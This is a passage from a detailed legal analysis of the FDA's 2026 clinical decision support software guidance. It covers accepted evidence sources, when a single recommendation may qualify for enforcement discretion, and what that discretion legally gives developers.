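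The statutory test doesn't consider how complex an input is, so a complex document such as a 40-page discharge summary still counts as medical information. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* departs from that test when it describes exempt software as avoiding images, signals, patterns "or other complex inputs".

### From clinical conversation to accepted sources

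An input that is not an image, signal or pattern must also satisfy Criterion 2, which requires "medical information about a patient or other medical information". Medical information about a patient covers facts about the individual, such as age, symptoms, diagnoses and certain test results.

In 2022 the FDA defined medical information about a patient as the type that "normally is, and generally can be, communicated" between professionals in a clinical conversation, or between a professional and a patient when making a decision. The agency took this to mean that the information's relevance to the decision was well understood and accepted. Results from medical devices and laboratory tests generally qualified if clinicians used them in line with the product's labeling.

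This test depended on what clinicians usually say to each other, which is hard to establish. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that it was not at all clear what information the FDA had in mind. McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) inferred that the information had to be something clinicians routinely discuss with patients and both readily understand. This reading was probably too strict, because the FDA's definition also covered conversations between professionals, and two transplant specialists will discuss figures that most patients wouldn't understand. But the definition was loose enough for a careful law firm to read it that way.

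The 2026 text begins more broadly, with information that clinicians use in a patient's care or that relates to that care. Such information "may generally be communicated" in a clinical conversation, but whether clinicians commonly discuss it is no longer decisive by itself. "Well-understood and accepted sources" must support the information's relevance to patient care, and the reader must be able to understand it properly in context. Cooley and AGG both read this as allowing more kinds of patient data.

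The phrase "well understood and accepted" described the relevance of the information in the 2022 guidance, but now describes the sources that support it. Developers therefore have to look for proof in the medical literature rather than in how clinicians talk, which is an improvement because other people can check the literature.

Faruq and Deoras didn't name an input that newly qualifies under the 2026 test, but pharmacy refill data is a plausible example. Suppose a program uses refill dates to calculate that a patient had blood pressure tablets available on only 60% of days, and lists options for a physician who is considering a second drug. In 2022, a cautious lawyer could have objected that physicians ask patients whether they take their tablets and seldom exchange a percentage. Under the 2026 text, the developer can point to published research that uses such refill measures to study whether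 treatment is working. The input probably qualifies, as long as the program explains what the percentage means.

Although the FDA has become more relaxed about information that is merely unfamiliar, the new test is stricter and more explicit about information with poor support. In the 2022 list of devices, every program that failed Criterion 2 also failed Criterion 1. The 2026 text includes one that fails Criterion 2 alone. According to the slides by Faruq and Deoras, it is a tool that drafts radiology reports using information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* points out this limit and a similar one in the FDA's cardiovascular risk example, where the software uses data without established relevance to its output.

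### Other medical information

The "other medical information" in Criterion 2 is the general medical knowledge that software needs, in addition to a patient's data, to make a recommendation. For example, a program can't recommend anything from a potassium level of 3.1 alone. It also needs information about what a low level means and which drugs make it dangerous.

The Act names peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines, and the FDA adds textbooks, approved labeling for drugs and devices, and recommendations from government agencies. The 2022 text also allowed information that had been "similarly independently verified and validated" as accurate, reliable, complete in its important points and supported by evidence. The word "independently" suggests that a developer's own confidence in its material is not enough.

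Exempt software may use published studies as well as clinical guidelines. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software matches facts about a patient to peer-reviewed articles on related topics. Another ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes that clinical studies have reported for similar patients. So a developer can build exempt software in a field that has good studies but no guideline.

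### Biomarkers, private data and recent findings

The new standard is easiest to apply to old and familiar information. Three kinds of newer evidence show where it becomes uncertain.

Suppose a company discovers a blood protein that seems to predict kidney failure. A laboratory reports the protein level as a single number, so a program that uses the number doesn't analyze a signal or pattern. But if the only evidence is the company's unpublished study of 400 patients, no accepted source supports the protein's relevance, and the program fails Criterion 2. The program would have a stronger case if a journal published the study, because the FDA's list and the Act both include peer-reviewed studies. One publication might still not be enough. A finding can appear in a good journal and remain disputed for years, and the FDA hasn't said how many studies make a source "accepted" or whose acceptance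 counts.

Acceptance also depends on what the software uses the information for. In an example about predicting deaths after lung transplants, the FDA excludes data sources that are not well understood and accepted "for the stated clinical use". A biomarker that physicians trust for diagnosing a disease may therefore not qualify when software uses it to predict who will respond to a drug. The 2022 rule about following a test's labeling also suggested that acceptance depends on use.

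Genetic data must meet both Criterion 1 and Criterion 2. The FDA's cardiovascular risk example excludes "variant genomic data" without established relevance, so variants with established relevance may be acceptable under Criterion 2, but a file of variants is still a pattern under Criterion 1. Judging by the EGFR example, it is safer to use the reported result of an authorized test, for the disease in which its developer validated it.

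Private datasets raise a different question, even when the patient information going into the program is ordinary. A hospital network might find in its own records that patients of a certain age with two common conditions do better on one antidepressant than another. Age and diagnoses clearly pass Criterion 2. It's less clear whether the software may use the general knowledge that connects them to the drug, because that knowledge comes from records outsiders can't inspect.

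One of the FDA's examples suggests that software trained on a private dataset can still satisfy Criterion 2. The program lists follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA classifies it as a device because it gives the clinician too little information about its inputs and data, so it fails Criterion 4. Under the FDA's convention, an example satisfies any criterion that the agency doesn't say it fails, so this one satisfies Criterion 2. The agency appears to treat undisclosed data mainly as a problem of explanation, at least where the patient information is familiar. It is stricter in the radiology example, where nobody can trace the information to an accepted source at all. How either example applies to the vast training data of a large language model is less clear.

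The FDA doesn't require developers to wait for guideline committees to act on a new trial, which can take years. If a large published trial shows that a drug helps a group of patients whom the current guideline does not cover, the developer of a program that cites the trial has a good argument that the program meets Criterion 2. The argument is weaker for a small trial that others have failed to repeat, and weaker still for a conference abstract or a manuscript that no journal has reviewed.

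### The dispute over new evidence

Covington listed novel data sources, proprietary algorithms and emerging evidence among the topics the 2026 guidance does not address. This claim is slightly too strong, given the examples above, but developers have good reason to want more than a few examples to infer a rule from.

The argument for keeping poorly supported inputs out of exempt software is that the FDA doesn't review the evidence behind such software. If a program uses potassium levels and a published guideline, people outside the company have already tested the connection between the two, but if it uses a new protein and an unpublished study, they may not have. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcomed the update, warned that programs offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if their developers haven't properly validated them.

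Clinicians are also less able to catch mistakes about information they don't know. A physician who sees a potassium level of 3.1 next to a recommendation to give potassium can tell that the advice makes sense, but can't judge whether 85 is a worrying level of a protein that medical schools don't teach. The FDA makes a related point under Criterion 4, saying that recommendations should be based on information whose meaning the intended user can understand independently.

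Developers can answer that the Act doesn't require accepted sources. It refers to "medical information about a patient", which in the ordinary sense includes a laboratory result for an unproven biomarker. Congress used "such as" to introduce peer-reviewed studies and guidelines as examples of other medical information, and didn't require everything else to be equally well established. On this view, a clinician's ability to understand the information should be assessed under Criterion 4, and the FDA has in effect assessed it twice.

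The textual argument is fairly strong for facts about a patient but weaker for general medical knowledge. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it, and both of the Act's examples are kinds of evidence that other experts have reviewed.

The practical complaint is that the rule keeps exempt software from using the information where it could help most. Physicians already know what to do about potassium levels, so a program that finds a useful connection they haven't noticed is more valuable to them, but the evidence for that connection will nearly always be new. The developer of an excluded program can still seek premarket review, though a small company may not have the money for the studies or be able to withstand the delay.

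A company in that position may remove the new input. Former FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others raised a similar concern about the 2022 guidance and generative AI, according to the National Law Review. They feared that developers would limit their products to avoid uncertainty over costly regulation. The maker of the kidney program could leave out the protein, rely on the usual blood tests and sell a less accurate product without review. Whether patients would be worse off depends on how well the protein really predicts kidney failure, which premarket review would have examined.

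The FDA could reduce this problem without accepting unpublished evidence. It could say, for instance, whether two independent peer-reviewed studies normally make an input acceptable when no guideline mentions it. For now, a developer with one good study has to make its own judgment or ask the agency about its product.

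## When software may recommend a single diagnosis or treatment

Criteria 1 and 2 cover the information that goes into software, while Criterion 3 covers the advice it gives. To meet Criterion 3, the developer must intend the software for "supporting or providing recommendations" to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Most developers know whether their users are professionals, but it is harder to tell whether a single suggestion, such as one named drug, counts as "recommendations". The FDA still says it does not, but since January 2026 the agency has chosen not to regulate some software that gives only one suggestion. Gonzalez and Newberger called the changes to this criterion perhaps the most significant in the new guidance, but "a bit confusing".

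### Supporting a clinician's judgment

In the FDA's reading, software meets Criterion 3 if it informs or influences a clinician's decision, and fails it if its developer intends it to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. The clinician is supposed to weigh the software's advice along with everything else they know about the patient, including facts that may not be in the record, such as a fear of needles.

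The agency gives several plain cases of software that meets Criterion 3, although it must still meet the other criteria to be exempt:

- An order set is a group of tests and treatments that clinicians often order together. When an adult arrives with symptoms of pneumonia, for example, the software lists the tests and treatments in the guidelines and the clinician picks from them.
- Guideline matching means finding the reference material that fits a patient. A program might read a diagnosis of high blood pressure in the record and bring up the current treatment guideline.
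- A ranked list puts the options in order of priority. If a patient's heart-monitor report gives a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, the software might list the possible treatments with the most suitable one first.

Because the FDA allows ranking, software can rank one option clearly above the others and still meet Criterion 3. It can also leave out options before the physician sees the list. In one of the agency's examples, a program identifies the class of over-the-counter drugs likely to work best for a patient's seasonal allergies and lists only the drugs in that class.

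There is no minimum number of options. When a caller asked about the number at the October 2022 FDA webinar, Jessica Paulsen said a list might have a couple of options, a few or many. But she thought that advice to do nothing, on its own, sounded like a single specific output. Another caller described a program that offers different kinds of treatment, such as physical therapy, medication or a procedure, and asked whether it also needed several options of each kind. Brendan O'Leary said the program seemed to be "on the right track".

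However, some of the plain cases contain only one suggestion. One is an alert to a physician that a test duplicates an earlier one, with advice to cancel it. Another is a reminder that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. The FDA doesn't explain why these aren't specific outputs. The reason may be historical. O'Leary said this part of the guidance covers product types from the 2014 federal report on health software, which came out two years before Congress wrote the exemption.

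### The 2022 rule against single outputs

In its earlier guidance, the FDA (2022) applied the rule against specific outputs broadly, to any treatment plan for a particular patient and any specific instruction about follow-up.

Two examples in that guidance show how strictly the FDA applied the rule. One program used a cancer patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to name a chemotherapy drug. The other analyzed medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data to identify patients who might be addicted to opioids. Neither involved an urgent decision, and both were devices only because their output was too specific to meet Criterion 3. A program that ranked several chemotherapy drugs could be exempt.

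Covington considered the rule difficult to apply, because developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when only one was clinically appropriate. For example, the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid is levothyroxine, a synthetic copy of the missing hormone. A program that recommended only levothyroxine would have failed Criterion 3. Its developer could have fixed this by adding an older preparation made from dried animal thyroid, but that would have made the advice slightly worse, because specialists don't usually recommend it.

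The FDA kept the rule for more than three years. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* reports that in answers posted on December 20, 2024, the agency still described exempt software as providing information or options rather than a single recommendation.

### The 2026 policy as a test

In 2026 the FDA kept the rule and added an enforcement policy. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against a software function if:

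1. the function gives a single recommendation or another specific output;
2. only one option is "clinically appropriate"; and
3. the function "otherwise meets all criteria" for exemption.

The third condition means that the software must fully meet Criteria 1, 2 and 4. Parts of Criterion 3 probably still apply, namely that the user must be a health care professional (HCP) and that the developer must not intend the software to replace or direct that person's judgment. In their March 2026 slides, Faruq and Deoras excluded a program that establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images, partly because it analyzes images and partly because it "directs HCP's judgement".

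The FDA's examples suggest how a developer can offer one option without directing the clinician. In all seven examples that qualify for the policy, the FDA specifies that a professional considers or reviews the output, and in three the professional also revises and finalizes it. A program that proposes a drug and waits for the physician to accept, change or reject it fits this description, but one that places the order itself probably doesn't.

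A program that names one antibiotic when three would work equally well fails the second condition, even if its choice is good. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, written by a consultant to software companies, warns that many people wrongly think the FDA now permits any single output. Hardian Health suggests that the agency still expects a list of every appropriate option but accepts that some lists have only one item.

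That is good advice for designing software, but it isn't quite how the FDA applies the law. Software that lists only one option still fails Criterion 3, but the agency declines to act on the failure.

### Whether a single recommendation meets Criterion 3

Law firms disagree about whether software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment can meet Criterion 3. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists three of the FDA's examples and describes each as software that "could satisfy Criterion 3". AGG goes further and describes several of them as Non-Device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA is saying that such software fails Criterion 3 but that it has decided not to regulate it.

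Gonzalez and Newberger are right. Just before announcing the policy, the FDA writes that software with a specific output "fails Criterion 3" because its purpose is not to support or provide recommendations. The FDA also would not need enforcement discretion if the software were exempt. The slides by Faruq and Deoras confirm that the software is not exempt, labeling each of the seven examples "Meets all criteria except for Criterion 3".

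The mistake is understandable because the FDA put the examples in its discussion of Criterion 3 and introduced them as software that "otherwise meet the criteria". It calls every excluded variant a "device software function" but never uses that label for the software that qualifies, so a reader could easily conclude that this software is not a device. Arnold & Porter was also writing in January, seven weeks before the presentation.

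In its list of devices, the FDA also changed the entry for a program for diagnosing bleeding in the brain from near-infrared images. In 2022 the agency said the program failed Criteria 1, 2 and 3. The 2026 text mentions only Criteria 1 and 2, which under the FDA's convention means that the program meets Criterion 3. This is probably an editing error, since the agency still says that similar programs fail Criterion 3 because they give a specific diagnosis.

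One new example meets Criterion 3 even though it points to a single drug. The program uses a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to notify the clinician that the patient is in the population for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. It closely resembles the chemotherapy program that the FDA listed as a device in 2022 and has since removed from its list. At the March town hall, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that the new program meets Criteria 1, 2 and 3 and is exempt if it also meets Criterion 4.

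The FDA presumably distinguishes between reporting that a patient fits a drug's label and recommending the drug. The labels of several drugs may cover the same patient, and the program doesn't choose between them. An oncologist who sees one drug's name on the screen may not find the distinction very meaningful, but a developer can use it by limiting the message to what the label supports. The message "this patient is within the approved population for drug X" can be exempt, while "give drug X" at best qualifies for enforcement discretion.

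### The FDA's examples

The table shows the seven examples and the changes that would bring each one back under the FDA's active oversight.

| Covered by the policy | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Also uses genetic variants without established relevance (fails Criteria 1 and 2); predicts an event in the next 24 hours (fails Criterion 4) |
| Creates a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyzes PET scans (fails Criterion 1) |
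| Recommends a specific antibiotic | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection (fails Criterion 1) |
| Drafts a report summary and diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image itself (fails Criterion 1); uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources (fails Criterion 2) |
| Suggests possible diagnoses, or only one if the others are "highly improbable" | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or other signals (fails Criterion 1 and directs judgment) |
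| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury (fails Criterion 4) |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements (fails Criterion 4); uses images, genomic data or other sources that are not well accepted for this use (fails Criteria 1 and 2) |

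The cardiovascular program uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that the heart releases under strain. These are ordinary medical information, unlike the unproven genetic variants in the table. A prediction for the next 24 hours fails instead because the clinician has too little time to review its basis.

Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear how far ahead a program must predict to benefit from the policy. The transplant example shows that 90 days is acceptable, at least for planning an operation, but the FDA gives no example between 24 hours and 90 days.

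The antibiotic program uses the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics to help predict which bacteria are responsible and which drugs they may resist. In the excluded version, the software also analyzes spectroscopy data, which records how a sample interacts with light, so it diagnoses the infection from a signal. A developer could presumably avoid this by using a laboratory's reported identification of the bacteria instead.

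The treatment plan for cognitive impairment is the clearest departure from the FDA's 2022 guidance, which listed patient-specific treatment plans among the outputs that fail Criterion 3. These plans still fail it, but the agency now does not intend to enforce its device requirements for some of them. The program bases the plan on the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and may suggest medication. A clinician must then review, revise and finalize the plan. The policy does not cover the program if it also analyzes positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show activity inside the brain.

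In the radiology example, a radiologist examines the scan and writes down the findings, such as an 8-millimeter solid nodule in the right lung. The software turns these notes into a summary for the report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. The radiologist then corrects and approves the text. If the software measures the nodule instead of the radiologist, it is analyzing a medical image and fails Criterion 1, even if the report is identical.

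Covington took this example as a sign that the FDA is open to AI tools for writing clinical documents. But it noted that the agency has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the CDS criteria. A program that only edits a radiologist's wording might therefore need no enforcement policy, though one that adds a diagnosis probably does.

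The examples give developers a good idea of which inputs and timescales to avoid, but little guidance on the policy's central condition, that only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA describes ten excluded variants, and none is excluded because a second option was also appropriate. The agency also doesn't establish that the qualifying programs meet the condition. When Deoras presented the cardiovascular, cognitive impairment and antibiotic programs in March, he said they qualified "assuming" that each had one clinically appropriate output. Many infections respond to several drugs, so a developer can't conclude from the antibiotic example that its own antibiotic program is covered.

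### How a risk score can be the only option

In 2026 the FDA deleted its statement that risk scores and warnings of a possible disease fail Criterion 3. The deletion could be read to mean that risk scores now meet the criterion.

Software that gives a single recommendation is still a device, according to Faruq and Deoras. When the town hall moderator asked whether software that produces a single risk score is exempt or is a device under enforcement discretion, Deoras said it falls under enforcement discretion if it meets all the other criteria. The FDA's list of devices is consistent with this answer, since a program that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care still fails both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4.

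The deletion also affects fewer products than it might seem to. At the FDA's 2022 webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked about scores that clinicians had agreed on, such as the Wells score for a blood clot in the lung and the ASCVD score for heart attack and stroke. Paulsen replied that the agency already had a policy of not enforcing device requirements against simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, including risk scores from clinical guidelines. The new policy therefore matters most for more complex or less familiar scores, such as one that a company developed by applying machine learning to hospital records.

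It's not obvious how such a score fits the policy's wording. The condition that only one option is appropriate makes sense for treatments, because a clinician can choose between drugs. But a 12% risk of a heart attack isn't something a clinician can choose, and a list of percentages to pick from would be useless.

Deoras's answer suggests a way around this problem. He said enforcement discretion applies "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate". On this reading, the developer has to show that giving the clinician a score makes sense, not that every other score would be wrong. For example, a ten-year risk of heart disease is useful for a healthy 50-year-old who is considering a cholesterol drug, but not for a patient with months to live.

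The FDA could apply its condition more strictly. Suppose two published calculators put the same patient's risk at 6% and 9%, and physicians usually offer treatment above 7.5%. Neither result is clearly the only appropriate one, and a program that displays just one in effect decides whether the patient crosses the threshold. Under the stricter reading, that program would not qualify.

The FDA probably intends the looser reading, because researchers have published competing calculators for many common diseases and the strict reading would exclude most of them. But the support for this reading is one spoken answer, and its wording doesn't appear in the guidance. A careful developer could name the calculator and mention that others may give different results, which would also help the clinician review the score.

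The status of software that flags a possible disease is less clear. The FDA dropped the opioid addiction program from its list of devices without moving it to another list. The program might now qualify for enforcement discretion if its use of prescription patterns and geographical data meets the criteria on inputs. Its developer would still have to argue that addiction was the only appropriate diagnosis to suggest, which is difficult for a program that identifies only possible cases. A patient who refills painkillers early, for example, may have badly controlled pain rather than an addiction.

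### What "clinically appropriate" means

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as both Arnold & Porter and Covington point out. The National Law Review adds that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate option.

The guidance comes closest to a definition in its example about suggesting diagnoses, where software may present a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". A remote possibility therefore doesn't count as a second option. This test works fairly well for diagnosis, because a patient either has a disease or doesn't, and probability is a sensible way to rule diseases out. It works less well for treatment, because two treatments can both be good choices for the same patient.

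The guidance is harder to apply when medical guidelines conflict. Suppose a program advises physicians on when to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure. A healthy 70-year-old has an upper reading of 142. One medical society recommends starting a drug at 130, while another recommends waiting until 150. The program follows the first guideline and recommends a drug.

On a strict reading, the policy doesn't cover this recommendation, because both societies are respectable and waiting is therefore also clinically appropriate. This reading is the most natural one of the FDA's words, which refer to the only appropriate option, not the only option in the developer's preferred source.

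The developer could reply that only one option is appropriate under the guideline the software follows, which the program clearly identifies. But this reply makes the condition almost meaningless, because most guidelines are written to give an answer, and a developer could nearly always find one that leaves a single option. The condition would mean even less if a developer could rely on its own algorithm to decide what is appropriate.

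The FDA's examples are broader than the strict reading, though. Physicians could reasonably disagree about many treatment plans for cognitive impairment, or about when to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon. These would be strange examples if the agency meant to cover only cases in which no competent physician would choose anything else. It may mean something between the two readings, such as an option that most specialists would choose for the particular patient, but developers can't confirm that from the guidance.

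For some men with prostate cancer that has not spread, surgery and radiotherapy offer similar chances of survival but have different side effects. Both are clinically appropriate, and the choice depends largely on which side effects the patient would rather risk. A program that recommends only surgery for these men fails the FDA's condition, even if surgery is the more common choice at the hospital using it.

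The answer may change if the program takes the patient's preferences into account. The FDA includes them among the inputs to the cognitive impairment program, so it apparently accepts that only one option may be appropriate for a particular person. If a man has firmly refused surgery, a program could reasonably recommend only radiotherapy. But preferences are more likely to change than most facts in a medical record. The man may have refused before anyone explained the alternative to him, and if the program no longer shows surgery, his physician has less reason to raise it again.

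The safest approach is to let the number of recommendations vary with the patient. The program in the diagnosis example presents several possibilities or only one, depending on the case. A blood pressure program could show one recommendation when the guidelines agree and both when they don't. Hardian Health asks how manufacturers are supposed to justify that only one option is appropriate. With a program of this kind, they can at least point to its rule for when to show more.

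This approach doesn't make the diagnosis program exempt, because the FDA judges the function as a whole and the program fails Criterion 3 even though it sometimes gives a list. To qualify for the statutory exemption, a developer would have to show several options every time, even for patients who have only one good one. The FDA's reading therefore still gives developers a reason to add weak alternatives, although the new policy makes it much less pressing.

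### The argument from the plural

The FDA needs a basis in the Act for its view that a single recommendation fails Criterion 3. In 2022 it relied on an argument about automation bias, but it has since dropped the sentences that linked that bias to single outputs. That leaves the Act's wording, particularly the plural "recommendations", which the agency stressed when it rejected the Clinical Decision Support Coalition's petition in January 2025.

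Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Congress exempted software only if its purpose is "supporting or providing recommendations".
2. "Recommendations" is plural, so it means more than one.
3. What matters is how many recommendations the clinician receives for one decision about one patient.
4. Software with a single specific output gives the clinician at most one recommendation for each decision.
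5. Therefore, such software does not meet Criterion 3.

The first premise repeats the Act. The second conflicts with a general rule for reading federal statutes. Under 1 U.S.C. § 1, words in the plural include the singular "unless the context indicates otherwise". A court would therefore start by assuming that "recommendations" covers a single recommendation, and the FDA would have to show that the context indicates otherwise.

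The FDA's best evidence is probably in Criterion 4, where Congress wrote that the professional should not rely primarily on "any of such recommendations" when making a decision about an individual patient. "Any of" could imply that the clinician has several recommendations to compare. But the phrase fits equally well if the software gives one recommendation per patient and Congress didn't want clinicians to rely primarily on any of them.

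Other parts of the exemption weaken the FDA's reading of Criterion 3. Criterion 2 mentions "clinical practice guidelines" in the plural, but nobody thinks a program has to use two guidelines. Criterion 1 refers to "a medical image" in the singular, yet the FDA applies it to a program that analyzes whole sets of CT or MRI images. The agency doesn't treat singular or plural as decisive in either criterion, so it would need a reason to do so in Criterion 3.

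The third premise is weaker still, because people often use the plural for something that happens repeatedly. A librarian who suggests only one title to each reader still provides book recommendations. Criterion 3 describes the purpose of a software function, which clinicians may use thousands of times. A program that names one antibiotic for each of 500 patients has provided 500 recommendations.

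The FDA's straightforward examples also contradict this premise. A reminder about breast cancer screening gives the physician one suggestion about one patient, as does an alert that advises cancelling a duplicate test. Both would fail Criterion 3 if the plural required several options for each decision, but the FDA lists them among the functions that meet it.

The FDA could defend its conclusion without relying on the number of outputs, by arguing that a recommendation leaves the decision to someone else and a directive doesn't. This distinction is sound, and it supports the FDA's rule against software that replaces or directs a clinician's judgment. It doesn't support a rule against single outputs, because a colleague who says "I'd start her on levothyroxine" has made a single recommendation without directing anyone. A list can also be directive, for example if the software prevents the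 physician from ordering anything else.

The agency could also appeal to Congress's evident purpose of keeping the clinician in charge, since several options may well encourage more thought than one. But Congress addressed excessive reliance directly in Criterion 4, by requiring that the clinician be able to review the basis for the advice. According to Covington, many people believe the FDA's emphasis on the plural went beyond what Congress intended.

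On balance the argument is weak, which may help explain the form of the new policy. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the FDA hadn't adopted a broader reading of Criterion 3. The agency may have avoided doing so because it had told the Coalition less than a year earlier that the plain language of the Act supported the narrow reading. An enforcement policy let it change the result for many developers without admitting that the Coalition had been right about the law.

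The difference would matter most to developers who can't meet the policy's central condition, that only one option is clinically appropriate. If a court rejected the argument from the plural, a program that named one antibiotic when three were suitable could meet Criterion 3. If it also met the other criteria, it would be exempt under the Act, and its developer would no longer have to meet that condition.

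## What enforcement discretion gives a developer

A developer can sell software covered by the single-recommendation policy without premarket review, as if it were exempt. But the FDA can remove the policy, because it is one sentence in a guidance document, while the exemption comes from an Act of Congress.

### Two antibiotic programs

Suppose two companies sell programs that help physicians choose an antibiotic. One program always lists several suitable drugs, with the best first. The other names a single drug, and only when a patient has just one appropriate option. Both meet Criteria 1, 2 and 4 because they use ordinary entries from the medical record and give the physician enough information and time to check the advice, but only the program that lists several drugs meets Criterion 3.

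| | List program | Single-drug program |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Not a device | A device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate |
| What the FDA could do tomorrow | Argue that the program fails a criterion, or start the formal procedure for regulating exempt software | Withdraw the policy, or decide that the program doesn't qualify for it |
| What a court could review | Whether the program meets the four criteria | Whether the program meets Criterion 3 after all, but probably not the FDA's choice to leave it alone |
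| What a later administration could change | The FDA's reading of the criteria, but not the criteria | The whole policy |

The FDA does not intend to enforce "requirements under the FD&C Act" against qualifying software, and those requirements include registration and injury reports as well as premarket review. They still apply in law, so if the single-drug program is a type of device that needs clearance, its developer breaks the Act by selling it without clearance. The developer is safe in practice because the FDA has said it doesn't plan to enforce the Act against such software and private parties can't sue to enforce it.

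This matters when the developer describes its product to others. A hospital might ask for a written promise that the software is not a medical device. The maker of the list program can give that promise, but the maker of the single-drug program can't, even though neither has to deal with the FDA.

### How the FDA could change its position

The FDA could end the policy just by publishing a new version of the guidance, without showing that any program had harmed a patient. It might give developers time to comply, but it doesn't promise this in the guidance. When asked about a grace period in 2022, the FDA said that the law hadn't changed, but that answer wouldn't be adequate for software that the agency had openly agreed to exempt from enforcement.

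The FDA could also keep the policy and decide that it doesn't cover a particular program. For the single-drug program, the agency might conclude that a second antibiotic was also appropriate for some patients. The developer would have little to cite in reply, because the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

The FDA's view of a product can change quickly. In July 2025 it sent WHOOP a warning letter saying that the blood pressure estimation feature on the company's wearable was a medical device. WHOOP publicly disagreed. Six months later, as Arnold & Porter point out, the FDA's revised wellness policy described a very similar product as a general wellness product. That change favored WHOOP, but the FDA could also reverse its position against a developer relying on enforcement discretion.

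The policy does restrain the FDA's staff, who under the agency's own rules may depart from guidance only with appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. A developer can also ask the agency about a particular product before selling it, as FDA officials suggested at the March 2026 town hall.

The list program is harder to bring under regulation, but the FDA could still do so without the formal procedure by reading the criteria more narrowly and arguing that the program had never been exempt. Many developers thought the agency had done this in 2022.

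### What a court could review

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the main Supreme Court case on decisions not to enforce a law, death row prisoners had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA refused, and the Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A competitor that sued to make the FDA act against the single-drug program would therefore probably lose.

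This rule has limits. The Court left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that the agency has abandoned its legal duties, and some lower courts have been more willing to review a general policy than a decision about one product. In 2019, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups, a federal court in Maryland struck down FDA guidance that had let e-cigarettes stay on the market for years before their makers had to apply for review. A similar challenge to the single-recommendation policy would be weaker, because that policy is much narrower and Congress expressly preserved the FDA's enforcement discretion over device software.

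*Chaney* protects the FDA's decision to leave the single-drug program alone, but it wouldn't help the developer if the agency changed its mind. A 2020 case about DACA, a policy that shielded some immigrants from deportation, might help more. The Supreme Court overturned the government's attempt to end DACA, partly because officials hadn't properly considered how people relied on it. But DACA also made those immigrants eligible for work permits and other benefits, whereas the FDA's guidance states that it creates no rights. Even if a challenge succeeded, the FDA might only have to explain itself better before withdrawing the policy.

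The developer would have a stronger case on the meaning of the Act. For 40 years, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the FDA sued the developer of the single-drug program, the developer could argue that one recommendation is enough for Criterion 3 and that the program had always been exempt. The FDA's argument from the plural "recommendations" is weak, and the judge wouldn't have to accept it.

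*Loper Bright* may change less here than it seems, because courts already tended to give guidance documents less deference than formal regulations. Courts can still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. The FDA settled on its rule against single outputs almost six years after Congress passed the Act, which weakens the case for giving that rule weight.

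### Why the FDA didn't reinterpret the Act

The FDA could have given developers more security by deciding that a single recommendation meets Criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger observed that enforcement discretion gives developers the same outcome but leaves the FDA free to withdraw the policy.

The FDA hasn't explained why it chose enforcement discretion. One likely reason is that it had defended its old reading of Criterion 3 less than a year earlier. Discretion also lets the agency attach conditions that aren't in the Act, such as the requirement that only one option be clinically appropriate. If single recommendations met Criterion 3, the FDA would lose that condition and could regulate an exempt program for its risks only through the formal procedure.

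Discretion also makes it less likely that a court will consider the FDA's reading of Criterion 3, which is the agency's weakest legal argument. The most sympathetic challenger would be a company whose software recommends the only sensible treatment, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Under the new policy, the FDA leaves that company alone, so the company has little reason to sue.

Danzis and Dworkin (2026), Covington lawyers who advise companies on FDA matters, give more weight than Gonzalez and Newberger to the difference between the two approaches. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, they accept that developers gain flexibility in the near term, but warn that enforcement discretion is "policy rather than law" and may not last from one administration to the next. They argue that companies should consider this when making long-term decisions about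 products and investment.

Both views are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how easily the developer could change its product. If the FDA withdrew the policy, the maker of the single-drug program could probably add other antibiotics to the output and claim the exemption. The advice might be slightly worse, but the company could keep selling the program. A company that sells a complex risk score can't turn the score into a useful list, so it would have to seek premarket review or leave the market unless another FDA policy covered the score.

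### The missing comment period

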